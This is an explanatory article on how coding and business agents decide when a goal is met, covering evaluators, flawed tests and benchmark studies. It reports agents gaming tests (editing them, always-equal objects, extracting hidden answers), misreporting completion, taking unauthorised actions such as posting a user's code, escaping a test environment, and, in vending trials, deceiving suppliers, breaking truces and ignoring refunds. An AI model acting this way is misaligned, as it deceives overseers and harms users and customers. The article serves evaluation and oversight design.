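| The condition holds | The evaluator returns "met" | The working model marks the goal complete |
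| The condition can never hold | The evaluator returns "impossible" | The working model can report "blocked" |
| The agent needs help | The software returns control to the user after several turns without tool use or after certain errors | The working model reports "blocked" |
| The allowance runs out | The evaluator judges any limit written into the condition | The software marks the goal budget-limited |
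| The user withdraws the goal | The user clears it | The user clears it |

Other designs fall between these two. In Hermes, an agent described in Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, a separate model judges after every turn whether the goal has been met, but only from the agent's last response. If that response is "All tests pass", the judge may have little evidence beyond that claim. LangChain's *update_goal* describes a coding agent that can report being blocked or submit evidence of completion, but the goal completes only after a separate grading turn.

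### What each clause of a goal rules out

OpenAI gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak goal. An agent could save one millisecond and truthfully claim to have met it, or continue indefinitely because further improvement is always possible. The rewritten goal concerns the p95 latency of an online checkout, which is the time within which 95 per cent of requests finish.

| Clause | What it rules out |
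|---|---|
| Reduce p95 checkout latency below 120 milliseconds | Stopping after any improvement, such as a fall from 180 to 135 |
| Verify this with the checkout benchmark | Guessing the gain from the code, or timing an easier page |
| Keep the correctness tests passing | Saving time by skipping necessary work, such as validating a discount code |
| Use only the checkout service, the benchmark's test data and related tests | Speeding up checkout by altering a component that other parts of the shop need |
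| After each attempt, record the change, the result and the best next experiment | Repeating failed attempts, or leaving changes that nobody can explain |
| If the benchmark can't run or no valid path remains, stop and report the attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and the input needed | Claiming success without a measurement, or searching forever |

The longer version is much better, but it still has gaps. It lets the agent use the benchmark's test data without limiting it to reading that data. An agent could get below 120 milliseconds by editing the data so that every test customer buys a single item, without improving the shop. The writable ledger in AccountingBench had the same weakness. Whoever writes the goal should add that the agent may not change the benchmark or the tests.

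The measure also excludes the slowest 5 per cent of requests. One customer in twenty could wait ten seconds, and the agent would still meet the goal. If those customers have the largest orders, the shop may lose more from their waiting than it gains from everyone else's faster checkout.

When an agent checks its work repeatedly, a task that ends at the first pass tends to end on a lucky measurement. Suppose the condition is a p95 below 120 milliseconds, the true p95 is 125, and measurements vary around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. A single run then has about a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the agent makes ten useless changes and measures once after each, it has about an 82 per cent chance of getting a passing result and stopping. The task's author should therefore ask for repeated passes. Requiring three in a row cuts the chance of accepting a given useless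 change to 0.4 per cent.

How broad to make a goal depends partly on judgement. OpenAI warns that "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow, because the fault could be in another package, while "Improve the whole system" leaves nothing to audit. It recommends the goal of making the whole checkout test suite pass without changing how the service behaves for other programs. Anthropic suggests having an agent work through a backlog of reported faults until the queue is empty. An agent can also empty the queue by closing reports without fixing anything, so the condition needs to define valid reasons for closing a report.

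### Agents that misreport their own progress

If the working model decides when to stop, it must track its progress and report it correctly. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, September 2026) tested whether models can do this, using the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service test. An added instruction required the model to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the correct tag from the environment's state, without relying on the model's own report.

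Of eleven models that attempted the full set, four almost never added the tag. The other seven added it to at least 93 per cent of messages, but several were accurate only at certain stages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported correctly over 90 per cent of the time before acting and almost 90 per cent after finishing, but only 6 and 12 per cent of the time in between.

Most of the mistakes in the middle understated progress. In the five models that did worst there, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. That still makes about 8 to 16 per cent of GPT-5.5's reports during unfinished work false completion claims. Software that stopped at the first completion claim would sometimes stop too soon.

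Newer models tended to make the opposite mistake, reporting finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, but recognised only 48 per cent of completed tasks as complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became less accurate at the end, where all three models' wrong answers always gave an earlier stage. Many of these answers came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, so the models may have been waiting for that confirmation, though Wang and colleagues note that their data can't establish this. This error is probably less harmful than stopping early, although an agent that keeps working on a finished program costs money and can break the program.

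GPT-6 Astra's figures also depend on how strictly the scoring program reads the tags. The model wrapped every reply in a data format that the strict version didn't accept, so that version gave it zero at every stage. A loop waiting for an exact marker would have missed all the model's correct reports.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a test of twelve scripted scenarios with fixed histories, to control when reports were due. Six of the seven models in the main experiment reported significantly better at the end than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The models often left out the report or called the next tool when they should have reported. Telling a model the correct stage generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't fully explain it.

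In one experiment especially relevant to escalation, they removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was as incomplete as before, but false completion claims rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models. They made both changes at once, so the separate effects are unclear. A model may treat its own part as the whole task, so a goal that involves a handover needs the same separate end states as Muse's telephone bookings.

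### How agent software decides to stop

Wang and colleagues also surveyed seventeen widely used software frameworks for building agents to find what signal ends the loop. In thirteen, the signal comes from the model. Some of these stop at a marker in the model's text, some when the model calls a special finishing tool, and others when it replies without calling any tool. Three frameworks stop based on their own structured state or a fixed limit, and one had documentation too incomplete to classify. Wang and colleagues selected the frameworks by hand, so these counts don't estimate how common each method is across the industry.

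If a run ends whenever the model calls no tool, silence counts as completion, just as a customer's silence does at Intercom. In OpenHands, a coding agent that Wang and colleagues examined separately, a text reply without a tool call sets the status to "finished", even though the software has a separate status for stuck agents. Someone reading the status later can't tell whether the agent completed the task or just stopped to explain a difficulty.

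A further trial with eight models compared rules for ending a run. Under the no-tool-call rule, 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the model replied with text when it should have acted. Models required to give a progress marker completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than under that rule. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6 per cent of the runs that required a marker, whereas missing markers ended 22.7 per cent. The scenarios involved scheduling and customer support, so the proportions may differ for programming.

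Wang and colleagues conclude that software should check a model's report against independent information about the task wherever such information exists. Coding agents suit this approach because their environment can run tests and compare files without relying on the model.

### Completed tasks that exceed permission

An agent that accurately reports completing a task may still have done things the user did not authorise. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents stay within what the user allowed (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026). They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. A judging model scores completion and unauthorised actions separately.

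In one task, a programmer asks the agent to find the cause of a compilation error and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the programmer's account to post sensitive code in a forum reply. This run would pass a check of the diagnosis alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with three agent frameworks at low and high reasoning effort, in 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of all runs and in 19.1 per cent of the 6,327 that completed the task, so in these tests, finishing the task was almost no evidence that an agent had stayed within its permission. The rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model and its setup, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

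They go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. All the tasks come from situations in which an agent had already overstepped, and most add some pressure to do so. They also deliberately left the forbidden action possible in the sandbox. Agents may overstep less often in ordinary work. But the benchmark counts only the actions on its list, so it misses any other way of exceeding permission.

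In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5 per cent of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). A company that defends its agents only against hostile text will miss many cases of overstepping.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The difference persisted after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. However, a model may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevents violations. The simulated user also always refused proposals that exceeded the instructions, whereas a busy person might approve them without reading.

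This finding matters for /goal because the command lets the agent work without the user present. Starting a goal doesn't change the user's permission settings, so Claude Code may still ask before using a tool. But users who want an unattended run can combine the goal with auto mode, which removes those questions. If Codex does have to meet the same obstacle for three turns before it reports "blocked", it has time to look for a way around a missing permission. The goal should let the agent ask the user about permissions immediately.

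### What a separate judge fixes

Brownell told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is done. The progress study doesn't establish a claim that strong, because it didn't compare models judging themselves with models judging others. But a separate judge removes some of the failures the study found. Claude Code's evaluator runs after a turn whether or not the agent reports its progress, except when background work is still running. An agent that stops to talk halfway through receives "not yet met" and continues. An overcautious agent that has finished without recognising it can also stop, because the evaluator may return "met".

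The evaluator still has only the conversation to judge from. An agent may run the tests in one folder and report that everything passes. If the condition names the full test command, a careful evaluator will notice that its output is missing, but it can't run the command. It also can't detect that a change broke a program nobody mentioned. The problem is worse for a verdict of "impossible", because the evaluator has to rely on the agent's account of its own search to judge whether any approach remains untried.

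Long runs may weaken the evidence further. When a conversation grows longer than a model can process, coding tools replace older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that this made Codex lose the criteria for success. The user also asks for a warning whenever Codex infers completion from tests it wrote itself. This is a single complaint, but the warning would help anyone decide how far to trust a result.

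The risk that the evaluator ends a run too early also grows with each turn. If it wrongly returns "met" for unfinished work 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn, the chance of stopping too early over twenty turns is 33 per cent. Only a "met" verdict needs a second check, so the user can keep the cheap evaluator and run a more expensive check once, when the evaluator first accepts the work.

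If a program can test the condition, Claude Code offers an alternative called a Stop hook, which can run a script after every turn. The script runs the tests, so its result doesn't depend on what the agent shows. The result is reliable only if the agent can't edit the script or the tests. A script can't determine whether a design is easy to understand, and Brownell recommends leaving such decisions to a person.

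Neither kind of judge can undo an action. If the condition forbids posting code on forums, the evaluator may notice a post after the turn, when other people have already read it. Access limits that block the post protect the user better than a clause forbidding it.

A separate evaluator still has to apply the condition it is given. If the condition is an empty queue and the agent closes every report without fixing anything, the evaluator can correctly return "met". Using a stronger model as the evaluator may not help, because the fault is in the condition the user wrote.

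## Passing the tests and doing acceptable software work

An exit criterion can be exact and still be the wrong one. Spring AI Community's *Goals*, a guide for developers who build agents in Java, gives "Increase JaCoCo test coverage to 80% for the Judge API" as an example of a good goal and rejects "Make the code better" as too vague. JaCoCo reports how much of a Java program runs during its tests. The coverage goal is better because a program can measure the result and the agent can tell when to stop. But a line counts as covered once a test has run it, even if the test doesn't check what the line produced.

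Suppose an agent has to test a function that calculates the cost of an order and contains a mistake:

```java
int total(int price, int quantity) {
    return price + quantity;     // should be price * quantity
}

@Test void runsTotal()   { total(50, 90); }
@Test void checksTwo()   { assertEquals(4, total(2, 2)); }
@Test void checksOrder() { assertEquals(4500, total(50, 90)); }
```

Any one of these tests brings the function's coverage to 100 per cent. `runsTotal` ignores the answer, so it passes unless the function crashes. `checksTwo` compares the answer with the correct one, but it passes because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. Only `checksOrder` fails, because 90 chairs at $50 cost $4,500 and the function returns 140. An agent whose goal is coverage has no reason to prefer `checksOrder` and some reason to leave it out, since a failing test means more work.

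The agent can reach 80 per cent coverage without writing a test. If the existing tests run 600 of a program's 1,000 lines, coverage is 60 per cent. Deleting 250 lines that no test runs raises it to 600/750, or 80 per cent, even if the program needs those lines to handle failed payments.

Coverage is still useful for finding code that nobody has tested. To find out whether the tests verify anything, programmers can use mutation testing, in which they insert faults and count how many the tests catch. If they replaced the multiplication in a correct `total` with an addition, `runsTotal` and `checksTwo` would both miss the fault. Mutation testing is a much better proxy than coverage, but it requires running the tests again for each inserted fault.

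### Patches that pass and still need work

Tests written by a project's own developers usually check results, so passing them should mean more. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests. METR then ran the tests on the agent's patches (proposed code changes) and reviewed some of the patches by hand.

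The agent passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 patches METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project without further changes, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault found in review | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
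| The agent's own tests are inadequate | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the main function, passing patches had roughly the same problems as failing ones. Four patches are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern makes sense. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its 26 test cases can detect a split emoji, but it's hard to test whether the documentation would help anyone use the function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes assumes much stronger optimisation than this agent's, since the agent had partly completed both the documentation and the testing.

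METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, and 42 minutes on average across all 15 patches. The original developers had needed 78 minutes on average, so the agent may have saved a lot of work without finishing any of the tasks. These estimates are very rough, and METR made them by comparing each patch with the human solution, which a maintainer reviewing new work wouldn't have. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a small company might accept code that their maintainers would send back.

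METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers. The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a problem report and the project's code and writes a patch, and then hidden tests check whether the patch works. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

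METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the reviewers' own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent, so METR treated 68 per cent as a perfect score and divided the AI patches' acceptance rate by it. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers accept 25 of its patches. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives about 37, which reduces the gap to 23. Averaged over five models, the actual gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after.

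The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on only 47 patches and assumes that reviewers are equally inconsistent when judging human and AI work. A maintainer might also have recognised an old human patch and accepted it for that reason, which would make the adjusted gap too large. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a rejection.

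Some of the rejected patches were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests also missed the kinds of faults they are meant to catch. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better.

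The study does not establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose faster than maintainer acceptance by 9.6 points a year, but when METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

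The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that requires the solution to be written in one particular way. One problem asks for a diagram tool that can read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A correct solution that gives the helper a different name fails at the import, before the tests can check its output.

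In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. For example, one change to a mathematics library fixed three faults. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair correctly and still failed.

The faulty problems number about 82, or 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9. Further gains could therefore come largely from knowing what the tests required. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which implies that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the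 description didn't clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Faulty tests of this kind favour models that remember the original solution over competent models that haven't seen it.

METR had also looked for correct patches that the tests rejected, and found them on only one of 27 problems. The result differs from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI examined problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. That selection also makes OpenAI's audit a poor guide to tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass them.

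OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same set separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that overall about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

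This audit found lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, but the investigation led by AI agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. Agents used to audit a check will probably miss some of the ways incomplete work can pass it.

Even on the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound or not known to be broken. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones, by a lucky guess, from memory or because the test was too weak. Adding a fixed allowance for bad tests can't produce a fair score, because some of them lower the model's score and others raise it.

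### Tests that no honest solution can pass

An agent that meets a wrong test can report it or find a way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents find a way to pass, using tests that were made wrong on purpose. One version of each task changed a single expected result, for instance from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5, so that the test contradicted the written instructions. The other version kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5.

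The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the model to stop if it found a flawed one. Any pass therefore counts as a violation, with no need to guess what the model intended. Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. They checked that each altered SWE-bench test rejected the original human solution.

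GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. More capable models generally broke the rules more often, though newer Claude models did so less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, a value had to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrapped it in an object that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted how often it had run and gave a different answer the second time. Neither model changed a test in these cases, so a rule against editing tests would not have covered them.

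The prompt's wording made a large difference on short problems. GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85 per cent of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain any flaw, reduced the rate to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. Stricter wording had less effect on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

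### Letting the agent flag a task

The models may have carried on despite the order to stop because stopping didn't end the task. An agent could submit up to ten times, and after each failure the software showed it which tests had failed and let it continue. In the task with the two pieces of text, GPT-5 began with a correct solution. It pointed out that the test contradicted itself, declined to change the test, and submitted its work, which scored zero. It built the object that equals everything only after five failed attempts.

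Zhong and colleagues then gave the models another way to finish. A model that found an error in the task could submit the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`, and the run would end immediately. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the results were:

| Model | Violations without the flag | Violations with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | A much smaller reduction |

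Over 349 tasks, GPT-5's rates correspond to about 188 violations without the flag and 31 with it. This is direct evidence that escalation works as an end state, at least for some models. The prompt already contained the order to stop, and the flag mainly let a model finish by obeying it. The extra instruction may also have prompted the models to look harder for errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

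Giving a model a way to flag impossible tasks doesn't always stop it from gaming them, as Claude Opus 4.1 shows. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, cites a similar result from Anthropic's report on the later Claude Opus 4.5, which gamed impossible tasks 35 per cent of the time even though the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. This figure can't be compared with the 50 per cent for Opus 4.1 because the tests were different. A company that relies on flags should first give its own agent a few impossible tasks to see whether it flags them.

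An agent that can flag contradictory tests may also flag sound tasks by mistake. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks, 20 of which have contradictory tests. At GPT-5's rates, the option to flag would reduce the expected number of violations from about 11 to 2. If the agent also flagged 2 per cent of the 980 sound tasks, someone would have to check about 20 needless flags. That seems worthwhile if a false pass would put a faulty program into use. Zhong and colleagues report that the option caused only a relatively small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks.

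Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the models' average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised their average violation rate on contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. Loops such as Claude Code's /goal could also increase violations unless the agent has a usable way to report that the condition is wrong.

### One model, three measurements

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

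METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules. The middle column of the table applies each rule to an invented case in which a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented case | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
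| Discard the attempt | 4 of 6, or 67% | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours |

The invented model's work is the same under all three rules, but it falls below the 50 per cent mark under one and clears it under the other two. The choice of rule also leads to very different conclusions about the real model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says an estimate of 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

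Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have. Either assumption could be wrong. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

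Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the decision being made. A manager who wants to delegate a ten-hour job should count it, because passing a test by cheating doesn't produce a working program. Someone assessing how dangerous a model might be has less reason to, because a model that takes a shortcut when one is available may still be able to do the work without it. The lower figure, 11.3 hours, could therefore understate the model's ability. For the manager, even that figure may be too high if some of the cheating went undetected.

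### What better tests and review add

One strong reply is that these results only show the need for better tests. A program can check formatting and detect a missing documentation page, and a larger test suite can catch a patch that breaks something elsewhere. The maintainers in METR's study worked without their usual automatic checks, which would have caught some of the problems they objected to before they reviewed the code.

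Hiding the tests also reduces gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, it brought violations close to zero but lowered performance on the solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited the tests. It didn't prevent other methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test.

Agents also sometimes uncover hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which agents looking into how a test scored them went outside the test and into another company's systems.

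Hidden tests are less useful for detecting gaming afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where cheating was easy. Hidden tests added very little to detection, whereas a judging model was highly effective in clear cases. Zhong and colleagues also found that judging models caught 86 to 89 per cent of violations on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case the judge missed, a model had to stop a program from using two outdated settings. It instead gave the outdated setting priority to satisfy the altered test, and the judge accepted its explanation that this kept the program compatible with older versions.

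Better tests also take a lot of work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The later audit, which took at least another 828 reviews, still found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems they kept. OpenAI reports that AI agents now make such audits much more practical, but a company that wants one change to its own software will rarely have six engineers examine the test first.

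Human reviewers check things that tests leave out, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code. But review takes time and its results are inconsistent. Reviewers refused 32 per cent of human patches that had previously been accepted. Reviewing and repairing AI work may also take longer than people expect. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Leading models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified at the time. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

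A failed test is a better guide to whether maintainers would accept a patch than a passed one. In METR's sample, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on one problem in 27, but they would refuse about half of the passing patches. A team can therefore automatically send back patches that fail sound tests, and have a person review the rest before merging them. If an agent keeps failing the same test, the person should also check the test, since it may be impossible for a correct patch to pass.

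## Running a business with profit as the measure

A software patch is finished once the maintainers merge it, but running a business has no comparable endpoint. Profit is a clear measure, but an agent could always earn more. People who test agents this way usually choose an end date and check the bank balance on that day.

The balance is a proxy for how well a business is run, but it leaves out a lot. A dollar gained by lying to a supplier raises it as much as a dollar earned by selling a drink. Buying stock on the last day lowers it, even if the stock would sell at a profit the following week, and a lawsuit that arrives a month after the closing date doesn't affect it.

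The closing date also affects how customers fare. Suppose a vending machine sells someone a spoiled drink and they ask for $3.50 back. They normally buy one drink a week, on which the owner makes $0.65, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they will stop buying if the agent ignores them. With w weeks left, paying the refund raises the final balance only if

0.5 × 0.65 × w > 3.50

This holds when at least 11 weeks remain. In the last ten weeks, the agent scores higher by ignoring the same complaint from the same customer, even though the owner still owes the money. A longer measurement period helps with regular customers but not with customers who won't return.

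### A real shop in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instruction: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The agent would go bankrupt if its money fell below zero. The published wording therefore sets a condition for failure but none for success.

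Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing it was them.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and the largest drop in the shop's value came from buying cubes that it then sold at a loss. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.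 For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed, overnight and into the next morning, to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

Profit worked well enough as a measure here, since the falling balance reflected a badly run shop. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the instruction to make a profit had too little influence on the agent, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will pursue a proxy too hard.

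### Procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business added machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic made many changes at once, and its employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

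Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic. In effect, Anthropic put a small task with an exit criterion inside the open-ended one, because Claudius couldn't finish a quote until it had checked the price and delivery time.

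Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. So some of the generosity Anthropic wanted to curb may only have moved from discounts to refunds.

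Cash's figures weren't reliable either. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have made money despite having Cash as its chief executive, and notes that Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

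Some of the worst decisions would have had no immediate effect on the balance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire and the wage was well below California's minimum. Another employee stepped in.

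The agents still needed a lot of human help, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what that help would have cost a real business. Anthropic also lent the set-up to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where, according to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Andon Labs installed machines at other companies too, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven in all up to that month, with over $14,000 in sales. Sales alone don't show whether the machines made a profit. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

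### A simulated year

Andon Labs built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before opening the real shop. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the headline score is an average over five runs, and that the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

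Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in late July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. That is about 18 per cent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. The estimate does not come from a person playing the game.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed reports the $11,182 as Opus 5's result playing alone, though some press reports say it came from this contest.

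### How the high scorers behaved

Opus 5 invented rival bids while bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carry no clear penalty.

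Sol dealt better with customers than with competitors. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

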